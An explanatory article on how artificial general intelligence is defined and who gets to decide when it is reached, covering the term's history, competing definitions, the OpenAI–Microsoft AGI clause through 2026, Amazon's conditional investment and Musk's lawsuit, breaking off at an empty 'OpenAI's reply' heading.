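# Who Defines Artificial General Intelligence: Companies, Courts, Researchers and Public Bodies

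## What a definition of AGI decides, and who has a stake in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of intellectual work about as well as people can. Most people who use the term would accept that description, but they disagree about which work counts, which people to compare the machine with, how well it must perform, and whether it must be able to learn the work for itself. The disagreement had been academic for years. It gained financial consequences when companies raised money on the promise of building AGI and signed contracts under which its arrival would shift valuable rights from one side to the other. Legislators have since begun to write laws for the most advanced systems. Whoever words such a contract or law, or has the power to declare that a system fits the wording, has some control over its effects.

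### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. AI researchers took no notice of the paper, in which he warned that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would push rival states into a new arms race. By AGI he meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that armies or industries could use almost anywhere they would otherwise need a human mind. He did not require such systems to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a factory or planning a battle.

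Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about broadly capable AI. Their working title, "Real AI", implied that everyone else's AI was fake, so Goertzel asked friends for something better. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel (2011) writes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he decided against the existing phrase "strong AI" because it implied that other people's systems were "weak", and because philosophers already used it for the claim that a suitable program really has a mind. He also had doubts about the new name, conceding that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means.

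Money was an early motive for promoting AGI. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that a main goal of promoting the subject was to make it easier to "attract a lot of money or volunteer research collaborators" for his own projects. A workshop in 2006 and a first full conference in 2008 drew out researchers who had kept quiet about their AGI ambitions to protect their reputations. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, objected to the label. She calls it "a pejorative" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, because it implied that everyone outside the group was working on trivial problems. According to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a table of dated quotations, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom kept the term out of a survey of AI experts as late as 2014 because they feared it would tie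 their questionnaire to a particular camp.

Companies were less hesitant about AGI. DeepMind set out to build it in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence* (O'Brien, 2024) reported that by early 2024 Meta's chief executive had made "full general intelligence" the company's long-term goal and Amazon had a head scientist for AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) credits OpenAI with making the idea mainstream and venture capital with much of the promotion. Investment has also grown, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new funding.

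In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of its new model GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test.

### Four kinds of definition

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes AGI as a family of related concepts with different strategic implications. Most of these concepts belong to one of four kinds.

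Some definitions compare AI with the human mind. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, uses AGI for systems "at least as good as humans at nearly all of the cognitive things" people do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison more exact. It takes ten domains of ability, including reasoning, memory and perception, from a psychological theory of human intelligence and adapts human tests to AI.

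Other definitions are based only on the work a system can do. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". A system may satisfy such a definition even if it does the work in a way no human would.

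François Chollet, an AI researcher, rejects both approaches. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had. A machine with a thousand skills may do badly by this measure if it needed an enormous amount of practice to learn each one.

The last kind of definition is based on a system's effects on the world, regardless of its abilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, described "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose the term to include systems that lack many human abilities. The term is awkward to use in a contract because people can be sure of such a change only when it is well under way.

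The same system can be AGI by one of these standards and fall short by another. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that AGI came years ago because the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies in the same article that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several definitions to the common claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim could hold under a definition based on task performance, but it did not hold under definitions that require a full human profile of abilities or efficient learning. It could not be judged under economic definitions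 without evidence that machines were replacing workers.

Those results are already old, and a capable enough machine would presumably satisfy every definition on the list. The dispute is about the years before then, which contracts and laws have to cover. Some critics think no wording will help. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told *Scientific American* that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people, and that AGI is mostly a good marketing slogan. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that AGI is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does, so anyone who defines it also takes a position on what is worth building.

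### Definition, test, determination and consequence

Arguments about whether AGI has arrived often confuse four things that a contract must distinguish. An invented contract shows how they differ. Northlight, a developer, licenses its AI models to Harbour, a software company, for $50 million a year. Harbour gets every new model until Northlight builds AGI, and none after that.

- The definition is the words that say what counts: "a system able to do any desk job as well as a competent employee".
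- The test is the evidence. Northlight's system attempts 200 tasks, four from each of 50 occupations, and judges compare the results with the work of experienced staff without knowing which is which. It passes if it does at least as well on 90 percent of them.
- The determination is a decision by someone with authority. Here Northlight's board votes on whether the system meets the definition.
- The consequence is what changes afterwards: Harbour loses its right to later models.

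An event that changes rights or duties in this way, once somebody has determined that it happened, is a trigger.

Suppose a new system matches the staff on 184 of the 200 tasks, or 92 percent, which is a pass. Harbour objects because the 16 failures fall in eight occupations, two in each. The system therefore fails half the tasks tested in eight desk jobs, and the contract's wording was *any* desk job. Both companies accept the score and quote the same definition, but they disagree about whether an average across occupations is a fair test of the word "any".

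The pass mark has no effect until the board votes. If the directors never consider the question, the licence continues. If they declare AGI for a system that scored 80 percent, Harbour has to persuade a court that they broke the contract. No rights change hands if Northlight's chief executive tells an interviewer that AGI is here.

Northlight and Harbour could keep the same definition, test and vote but change what happens when Northlight reaches AGI, so that it owes Harbour a $200 million bonus and the licence continues. Under the old terms, Northlight had a reason to hold the vote early, because it could hope to sell its later models elsewhere for more. The new terms would give it a reason to delay the vote.

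### Three senses of independence

People who want an "independent" definition of AGI may want someone other than the company to write it, wording that does not refer to the company's own revenue or products, or someone other than the company to decide when a system meets it. A clause can have any of these without the others, as some variants of Northlight's contract show.

| Variant of the clause | Did someone else write it? | Is it free of Northlight's revenue and products? | Does someone else decide? |
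|---|---|---|---|
| Northlight's desk-job wording; its board votes | No | Yes | No |
| Northlight's wording: AGI arrives when its models have earned $10 billion in profit; outside accountants check | No | No | Yes |
| Harbour's lawyers write the same profit threshold; Northlight's board votes | Yes | No | No |
| A university group's published definition; Northlight's board votes | Yes | Yes | No |
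| A university group's published definition; an outside panel votes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's charter resembles the top row. The company wrote the definition, which mentions none of its products, and when it explained its governance in 2024, it left the decision to its board. The profit threshold also has a real counterpart. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mentions a requirement, from OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, of $100 billion in profits before anyone can declare AGI. An accountant who knew nothing about AI could check that figure, but it would measure how well a company sells, which depends on prices and competitors as well as on what its systems can do.

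The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has 33 authors from universities, nonprofits and several companies, so no single developer wrote it. But as Aguilera Briones observes, whoever applies it must still decide how to adapt the human tests, how to weight them and who certifies the result. A company could adopt the researchers' wording and make all those decisions itself.

How much each kind of independence matters depends on the clause. If the wording is loose, such as "most economically valuable work", the outcome depends almost entirely on who decides whether it has been met. A profit figure leaves almost nothing to decide, so whoever picked the number has the power. A company that can revise the wording on its own, or replace the panel, can later undo any of the three kinds of independence. A company with a stake in the definition can still write a good one, but the other side has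 less reason to rely on it.

### Who gains from an early or a late determination

A developer can have reasons to want AGI declared early and reasons to want it declared late. An early determination may release it from obligations to a partner, and the promise of AGI helps with recruitment. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist, told O'Brien that many researchers would choose an institute that aims at AGI, and has the resources for it, over an old-fashioned one. A late determination postpones any rules that apply only to AGI. It also lets the developer keep promising AGI, and Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises about an indefinite future keep attracting money because nobody can check them in the present. Aguilera Briones notes that the same firm may take either position depending on its audience. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, go further, writing that definitions vary "in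 ways that primarily suit the economic arrangements" of those trying to build AGI, or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. That is too sweeping for Nilsson's employment test, which predates both DeepMind and OpenAI, but it is fair to suspect such motives when a definition appears in a contract.

Investors usually gain from an early determination that AGI has been reached, because it raises the value of what they own, unless they have promised to invest more money when that happens. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to put $50 billion into OpenAI. 金融界's *亚马逊500亿美元全额投资OpenAI* (2026), an AI-written Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, says that $35 billion of this depended on a stock-market listing and a major AI breakthrough, and that Amazon paid in full although neither had happened. If that is right, Amazon's wish to invest mattered more than the conditions that protected it.

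A licensee in Harbour's position wants the determination to come late or never. Microsoft had the same commercial interest under the terms O'Brien described in 2024, which limited its rights to "pre-AGI technology".

Whether a rival developer wants a system declared AGI depends on whose system it is. The rival would rather not see a competitor declared first, because customers and staff may move to that competitor. But a company that competes with the licensee may welcome an early determination that ends an exclusive deal, and a developer that has fallen behind may welcome one that imposes new duties on the leader.

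If regulators' powers begin only at AGI, a late determination that it has been reached leaves them without authority when they need it, while an early one has them policing systems that may not warrant it. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that no single regulation could fit every definition of AGI, and that the choice of definition could change which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what they do.

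The public has the most mixed interest and the least say. People who fear harm from advanced AI should prefer a definition that is met too early over one that is met too late, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. Aguilera Briones makes this point about definitions meant to trigger precautions, and adds that a definition meant to settle a verdict needs to guard more strictly against false alarms. Declaring AGI too early could also give a company rights it had not earned. Most countries take their definitions from elsewhere. The 19 countries in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index produce about 6.6 percent of the world's output and receive about 1.12 percent of its investment in AI. OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated what AGI meant for the two of them in 2025 and again in 2026, but a government that buys its AI abroad has no part in such talks.

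## The OpenAI–Microsoft contract, 2019 to 2026

Those talks were about the AGI clause, the terms in the two companies' contracts that changed Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. Over seven years the companies changed the standard for AGI, who would judge whether it had been met, and which rights depended on that judgement. They announced some of these changes at the time, while others came out through leaks to journalists and, in 2026, a trial.

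### From a mission statement to a contract

OpenAI's charter dates from 9 April 2018, according to the list of trial exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory that relied mainly on donations. Its definition of AGI, which used the test of "most economically valuable work", was part of a mission statement, and no payment depended on it.

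The charter's wording is clear enough as an aim but much harder to apply as a standard. "Most economically valuable work" could mean more than half of all occupations, more than half of the hours people work, or the jobs that earn more than half of all wages. A system that could do any office job but could not drive a van or wash a patient might pass on wages and fail on hours. "Humans" might mean typical workers or the best in each trade, and the charter sets no limit on how much help a "highly autonomous" system may have. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that it may be impossible to measure how well a system does real work until employers use it widely, and that laws or ethical objections may slow that use whatever the system can do.

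OpenAI soon needed more money than donors would give. In August 2018 co-founder Sam Altman, who later became chief executive, sent fellow co-founder Elon Musk the terms for a planned for-profit arm. The terms began with a warning, quoted by The Verge, advising investors to think of their money as a donation because it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world".

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following year. OpenAI (2019) announced the deal that July and said it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The announcement, which Greg Brockman wrote, also described AGI in a new way, as a system able to master a field "to the world-expert level" and to master more fields than any one person. This standard differs from the charter's, because a machine could outperform ordinary workers at most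 paid jobs without being a world expert in anything, and one that had mastered several fields might still be unable to do most people's jobs.

The 36-page contract stayed private until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reported that it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The companies took this wording from the charter, changing only "systems" to "a system". That change could matter in a dispute. A collection of specialised programs, each better than people at its own kind of work, might satisfy the charter's definition, but the contract seems to require one system that can do most of the work.

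The software developer Simon Willison traced the clause through OpenAI's public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). He remarks that anyone signing an agreement that depends on AGI needs "something a little more concrete" than the charter. Microsoft did not insist on this in 2019, when its executives had few reservations because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. A vague condition matters little when both sides expect it never to apply, but by early 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion.

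### A decision for six directors

OpenAI gave the board of its nonprofit parent the power to decide whether a system was AGI. VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that any system the six directors judged to be AGI would be excluded from Microsoft's licences and its other commercial terms with OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier technology.

Lawyers who spoke to VentureBeat found this unusual but not improper. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle to reserving such a specific question for a board, and noted that company law generally expects directors to oversee whatever is critical to the mission. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer for start-ups, pointed to two safeguards: the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, and most of them were supposed to hold no shares in OpenAI. Casey still expected trouble.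 Some nonprofits, such as the Hershey Trust, own businesses outright, so no outside shareholder can object when the mission costs money. OpenAI had an outside investor, Microsoft, that could object.

The safeguards also depended on who the directors were. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. By July 2024 the board had eight members (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). Only Altman and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, had been among the original six.

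Microsoft had the most to lose if OpenAI's board found that AGI had been achieved, and it had some influence over who joined the new board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the 2026 trial that he had objected to two possible directors, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom OpenAI later appointed. According to GeekWire, he said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

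### What each company stood to gain or lose

A finding of AGI would have freed OpenAI to keep its most valuable technology or sell it to anyone. It would also have essentially ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which Reuters reported were about 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue by early 2026. On revenue of $50 billion a year, that share would be $10 billion. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* therefore says that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to announce AGI as soon as possible, and that Microsoft had an equally obvious incentive to obstruct the announcement.

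Microsoft's risk went beyond the payments. It had built products such as its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models, and Nadella told the court that Microsoft could not afford two supercomputers, one for OpenAI and one for its own researchers. By choosing OpenAI, Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency" on a supplier that could one day withhold its best work. Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI would have partly compensated it if a freer OpenAI had become more profitable, but the contract capped Microsoft's returns until 2025.

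Accounts differ on whether Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board declared AGI. The Information wrote in 2025 that Microsoft had access through 2030 unless the board made that declaration. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that a source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, including any AGI. If the 2024 source was right, the clause threatened Microsoft much less than most of the coverage suggested. However, OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* describes Microsoft as fighting hard in 2025 to stop OpenAI from limiting its access after AGI, which suggests that its access was not already safe.

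OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI. It ran its models on Microsoft's computers and would later need Microsoft's consent to become a more conventional company. A surprise declaration would have started a legal fight with the partner whose help it needed most.

### The $100 billion standard

In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the companies' agreement that year reportedly added a standard called "sufficient AGI". The Information described the standard in December 2024, based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits that its first backers, including Microsoft, could claim under their agreements, about $100 billion.

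The number came from OpenAI's financial structure, which limited how much its investors could earn, and not from any theory of intelligence. It makes sense as protection for an investor, because Microsoft would keep access to new technology until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay its early backers everything it had promised them.

The word "ability" makes this test hard to apply, because whether a system could earn the $100 billion is a forecast about prices, customers and competitors, and each company could hire experts to dispute the other's forecast. Accountants could settle the matter under the stricter reading given by The Decoder, in which the systems need to generate the returns first. OpenAI was losing money when the report came out and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so on that reading AGI could hardly have arrived before the 2030s, however good the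 models became.

It is also unclear how the profit standard fitted with the charter's wording. One 2025 Wired article describes sufficient AGI as a condition OpenAI had to meet in addition to the charter definition, while another describes it as a separate route, so that OpenAI could reach AGI by either standard. The Decoder's summary, which calls profit a "key addition" to the charter's test, and the phrase "only when" in The Information's account both fit the version with two conditions, but both accounts are based on the same documents.

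A second condition would have protected Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could no longer have ended Microsoft's rights just by finding that the charter definition was met. A separate route would have left the board's power intact and given OpenAI another way to end those rights. Microsoft had little reason to pay $10 billion for that, unless each route ended different rights.

### A worked example of the profit test

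Microsoft's own figures show how such a threshold could change. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion, about seven times its total investment of $13 billion. GeekWire reported that a footnote provided for an increase of 20 percent a year starting in 2025. Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about the memo in court in May 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the $92 billion a target.

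The arithmetic assumes that the profit test tracked this figure, although the reported standard also covered other early investors and may have been a fixed amount.

| Year | Profit a system must be able to generate |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $92.0 billion |
| 2025 | $110.4 billion |
| 2026 | $132.5 billion |
| 2027 | $159.0 billion |
| 2028 | $190.8 billion |

The threshold has risen four times, to about $191 billion, more than twice its original level, without any change in an AI system. A model able to earn $120 billion would have counted as AGI in 2025 but not in 2026.

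Competition could have a larger effect. Suppose OpenAI builds a system that can do nearly every desk job, and customers buy 50 billion hours of its work a year, about as much as 25 million full-time employees would provide. Each hour costs OpenAI $1 in computing. If no other company has anything similar, OpenAI might charge $3 an hour, earn $2 on each, and reach a $100 billion profit threshold in one year.

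Now suppose that two rivals release equally good systems and the price falls to $1.10. OpenAI then earns ten cents an hour, so even if it still sells 50 billion hours a year, it makes $5 billion and needs 20 years to reach $100 billion. Its system can do the same work as before, and the public is better off because it pays little more than a third of the earlier price. But by the profit test, the system is now much further from being AGI.

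A narrow product could also pass. A program that only chooses which advertisement to show each visitor to a website would reach $100 billion in four years if it added $25 billion a year to OpenAI's profits. The contract leaves unresolved whether such a program must also meet the charter definition. It would count as AGI if profit alone is enough, but not if the charter definition also applies, because it can do almost none of the work that people are paid for.

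The same point decides whether the board could declare the desk-job system AGI after prices fall. If the charter and profit conditions must both be met, the board could not do so, even if the system outperformed people at nearly everything they do in offices. If either is enough, the board could rely on the charter alone.

### The paper that OpenAI held back

While the profit standard was still secret, OpenAI gave its staff another way to follow its progress. At a company meeting in July 2024, Goldman recounts, it presented a scale with five levels:

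- Level 1 is AI that can hold a conversation, like the chatbots of the time.
- Level 2, "Reasoners", can solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
- Level 3 systems are agents, which can take actions.
- Level 4 systems can help with invention.
- Level 5 systems can do the work of an entire organisation.

Executives placed OpenAI at Level 1, close to Level 2. AGI did not appear on the scale. Goldman asked whether it would come at Level 4, Level 5 or a level not yet listed, and suspected that OpenAI preferred not to specify.

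An internal research paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", might have made things clearer, but OpenAI did not release it. Wired reported in June 2025 that the negotiations with Microsoft were part of the reason. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with the reporter, *WIRED's Kylie Robison on the OpenAI AGI paper suppression* (2025), OpenAI cited the negotiations as the reason.

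The paper treated general ability as a matter of degree, and TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause* notes that this challenged definitions under which a system either is AGI or is not. The contract depended on such a definition, so the paper would have been awkward to publish during the negotiation. If OpenAI had published a scale that put its models in the middle, Microsoft could have quoted it against a board that declared AGI a few months later. A scale that put them near the top would have helped OpenAI's case and alarmed Microsoft.

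The episode is good evidence that a financial stake in the definition of AGI can affect research as well as contracts. Other researchers had no chance to criticise the paper, test its levels on other companies' models or improve it, partly because the company employing its authors was bargaining over how AGI should be defined.

### The expert panel of October 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue profit but also has a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's agreement, and *OpenAI has an AGI problem* says that failing to convert by the end of the year could cost OpenAI up to $10 billion. Microsoft was therefore in a strong position to ask for changes to the AGI clause. The two companies had considered dropping the clause as early as 2024, but they kept it and changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached.

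Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Before the change, OpenAI's board alone had the power to declare AGI (TechRepublic, *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*).

Under the published terms, the expert panel could only confirm, or decline to confirm, a declaration of AGI that OpenAI had already made. It could therefore stop OpenAI from claiming AGI too early, which was Microsoft's main worry, but it could not act if OpenAI built AGI and did not declare it. Anyone who hoped the panel would warn the public of a dangerous new system would have had to rely on OpenAI to make a declaration first.

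The agreement also removed the risk that Microsoft would suddenly lose access to OpenAI's most advanced models. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, subject to safety measures. Other rights still depended on AGI, but not all on the same event.

| Right or duty | When it would end or change |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | After 2032, whether or not AGI had arrived |
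| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first |
| The exclusivity of Microsoft's licence, and of its Azure cloud service as host for the interface through which developers use OpenAI's models | "Until" AGI, with no mention of whether a declaration was enough |
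| Limits on the computing power of any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology | When OpenAI declared AGI |

The differences between these events could have mattered. Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in January and the panel had taken until December to agree. OpenAI would have kept sharing its revenue for those eleven months, because that duty ended only with verification. The limits on Microsoft's computing power would have ended in January, because they applied only before a declaration. The companies could have argued all year about whether Microsoft's licence was still exclusive. The full contract may settle that question, but the announcement does not.

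Access to research methods may have been more valuable than it sounds, because OpenAI's definition of research included models intended only for internal use. A developer may prefer to keep a very powerful system in-house, at least for a while, and Microsoft's right to such a system would have ended when the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models' designs, trained weights and the code for running them, which the agreement treated separately.

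Neither company published the names of the panel's members or explained who would choose them. The companies also didn't say what criteria the panel would use, what evidence it could demand, how long it could take or whether the losing side could appeal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* concludes that the companies with the most at stake were in effect making the decision themselves. That conclusion would be unfair if the panel's members had no ties to either company and had full access to the system, but nobody outside could check whether this was the case.

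The missing criteria are the most serious gap, because outsiders could not tell whether the panel was supposed to apply the charter's wording, the profit standard or something new. The profit standard had also become hard to apply. It was based on the maximum that early investors could earn, and GeekWire notes that the same restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns. That left no maximum for Microsoft from which to calculate the threshold. The companies may have fixed the threshold at an earlier figure, replaced it or dropped it.

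When chief executives Altman and Nadella discussed the agreement on a podcast, they made it clear that they had no shared definition of AGI or timeline for it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. The article also quotes a March 2025 post in which OpenAI no longer treated AGI as a sudden break, but saw the first AGI as one step in a series of increasingly useful systems. A panel that accepted this view would have had to pick one system from that series as the first AGI, and billions of dollars would have depended on its choice.

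Of the three kinds of independence, the panel offered only one, an outside decision, and only in part. The companies had agreed on the definition between themselves and kept it private, so outsiders could not tell whether it still depended on OpenAI's profits.

### From "unchanged" to irrelevant

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new funding, including money from Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their agreement still stood (OpenAI, 2026). The contractual definition of AGI, which the statement did not include, was unchanged, as were the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI, the revenue share and Microsoft's exclusive licence.

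Altman was already trying to avoid the problem in new contracts. Reuters reported that he told CNBC OpenAI was no longer making deals that would end when AGI arrived, because AGI was a "near-term thing". A termination date that nobody can define becomes a serious defect once one party expects it to fall within the length of the contract.

Two months later, the contract lost most of its dependence on AGI. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of Microsoft's revenue. The Information reported that OpenAI's payments are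 capped at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At a rate of 20 percent, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion in revenue.

Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, both read the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause. They are right about the payments, but the April announcement does not mention AGI, and it leaves out two terms of the October agreement that depended on it. Under that agreement, Microsoft's access to research methods would have ended when the panel verified AGI, and any AGI that Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology was subject to computing limits until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI itself. The companies may have abolished these terms, or the terms may remain in the full contract with a much smaller effect.

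Both companies gave something up to remove the uncertainty. OpenAI could no longer end its payments early by reaching AGI, but the payments were now capped and it could sell through Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft lost its exclusive position but no longer had to worry that a declaration of AGI would cut off its income. The new terms also left little reason to argue about what counts as AGI. When Brockman suggested in September 2026 that OpenAI had reached it, the remark could not affect the revenue share, whereas a year earlier it could have started a dispute worth billions.

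The companies avoided the problem of defining AGI by using dates and sums of money, which any court can read. This works for two companies mainly concerned with dividing income, but it would not work for a rule meant to apply when AI becomes capable of something dangerous, because nobody knows when that will happen.

### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI raised a similar question shortly before it stopped mattering for Microsoft. While the terms were still under negotiation, The Information reported that $35 billion of the investment depended on either an AGI milestone or a stock-market listing. The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* repeated the report and noted that Reuters could not immediately verify it. When the deal was final, Amazon said only that the $35 billion would follow an initial $15 billion "when certain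 conditions are met".

A condition of this kind would have brought OpenAI money from Amazon upon AGI, whereas the Microsoft clause would have ended Microsoft's rights. It would have given OpenAI another reason to declare AGI early, and it is compatible with Altman's refusal to sign deals that stop at AGI.

According to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, Amazon could buy its remaining OpenAI shares at any time, but had to buy them if OpenAI listed on a stock exchange or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. In the second case, it had five business days to do so. The definition of that event is redacted in Amazon's filing. It may have been the AGI milestone that The Information described, but the public text doesn't confirm this.

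The condition no longer has any practical effect, because Amazon has paid the full $50 billion. According to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, which summarises Amazon's quarterly report of 31 July 2026, Amazon paid $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after the second quarter ended. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) puts the resulting stake at about 5 percent. The payments are not evidence that OpenAI had met a secret test for AGI, since Amazon was free to buy the shares at any time.

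## A court is asked whether GPT-4 is AGI

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft left the decision about AGI to OpenAI's board. In February 2024 Elon Musk asked a California court to make that decision instead and declare that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, given it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. By the time he sued, he owned a competitor, xAI.

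### How the claim worked

Musk's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that he made a "Founding Agreement" with Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2015. Under it, OpenAI would be a nonprofit that developed AGI for the benefit of humanity and published its technology unless safety required otherwise. Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI. If GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it, and OpenAI had broken its promise to Musk by licensing it. Musk therefore sought a "judicial determination" that GPT-4 was AGI and outside the licence. He wanted the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased project he knew of from press reports, and on other OpenAI models still in development.

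Musk's lawyers used two definitions of AGI. Their own was "a machine having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", and they also quoted the charter's standard of "most economically valuable work" from OpenAI's website. There was a reasonable case that GPT-4 met the first definition, but a much weaker case that it met the second. The lawyers avoided this problem by writing that GPT-4 was superior to humans "on a wide variety of economically valuable tasks", which could be true even if those tasks were a small share of all the work people do.

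Much of the evidence came from exams. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam and in the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. It had also scored 77 percent on an advanced sommelier exam. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* objected that good results on structured exams do not by themselves indicate AGI, and that a model that passes some exams but does poorly on others does not meet OpenAI's definition.

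Musk's best evidence was a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The researchers gave GPT-4 difficult problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields, and found its performance "strikingly close to human-level". They concluded that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Microsoft stood to lose GPT-4 if a court agreed, which made this conclusion more persuasive coming from its employees than from Musk's experts. But Microsoft was also selling products based on GPT-4, so the praise served its interests too.

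The wording of the paper's conclusion is a problem for both sides because an incomplete version of AGI could be a weak AGI or something that is not yet AGI, and the licence had no category in between. Gary Marcus, a computer scientist quoted by Freethink, complained that scientists could not test the paper's central claim without access to the training data. A model that has seen similar problems in training may be recalling the answers.

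Musk accepted that the licence gave the decision to OpenAI's board. He argued that the directors who joined after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023 knew too little about AI to decide, and that Altman had picked them with Microsoft's approval. He said they would have "every reason to delay", so that AGI, like "Tomorrow" in the musical *Annie*, would always be a day away. But OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI, so the directors had reason to delay only if they put Microsoft's interests ahead of OpenAI's. As evidence that they might, Musk pointed to Microsoft's new observer seat on the board and its promised $10 billion investment, only a fraction of which it had paid when Altman was dismissed.

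### OpenAI's reply

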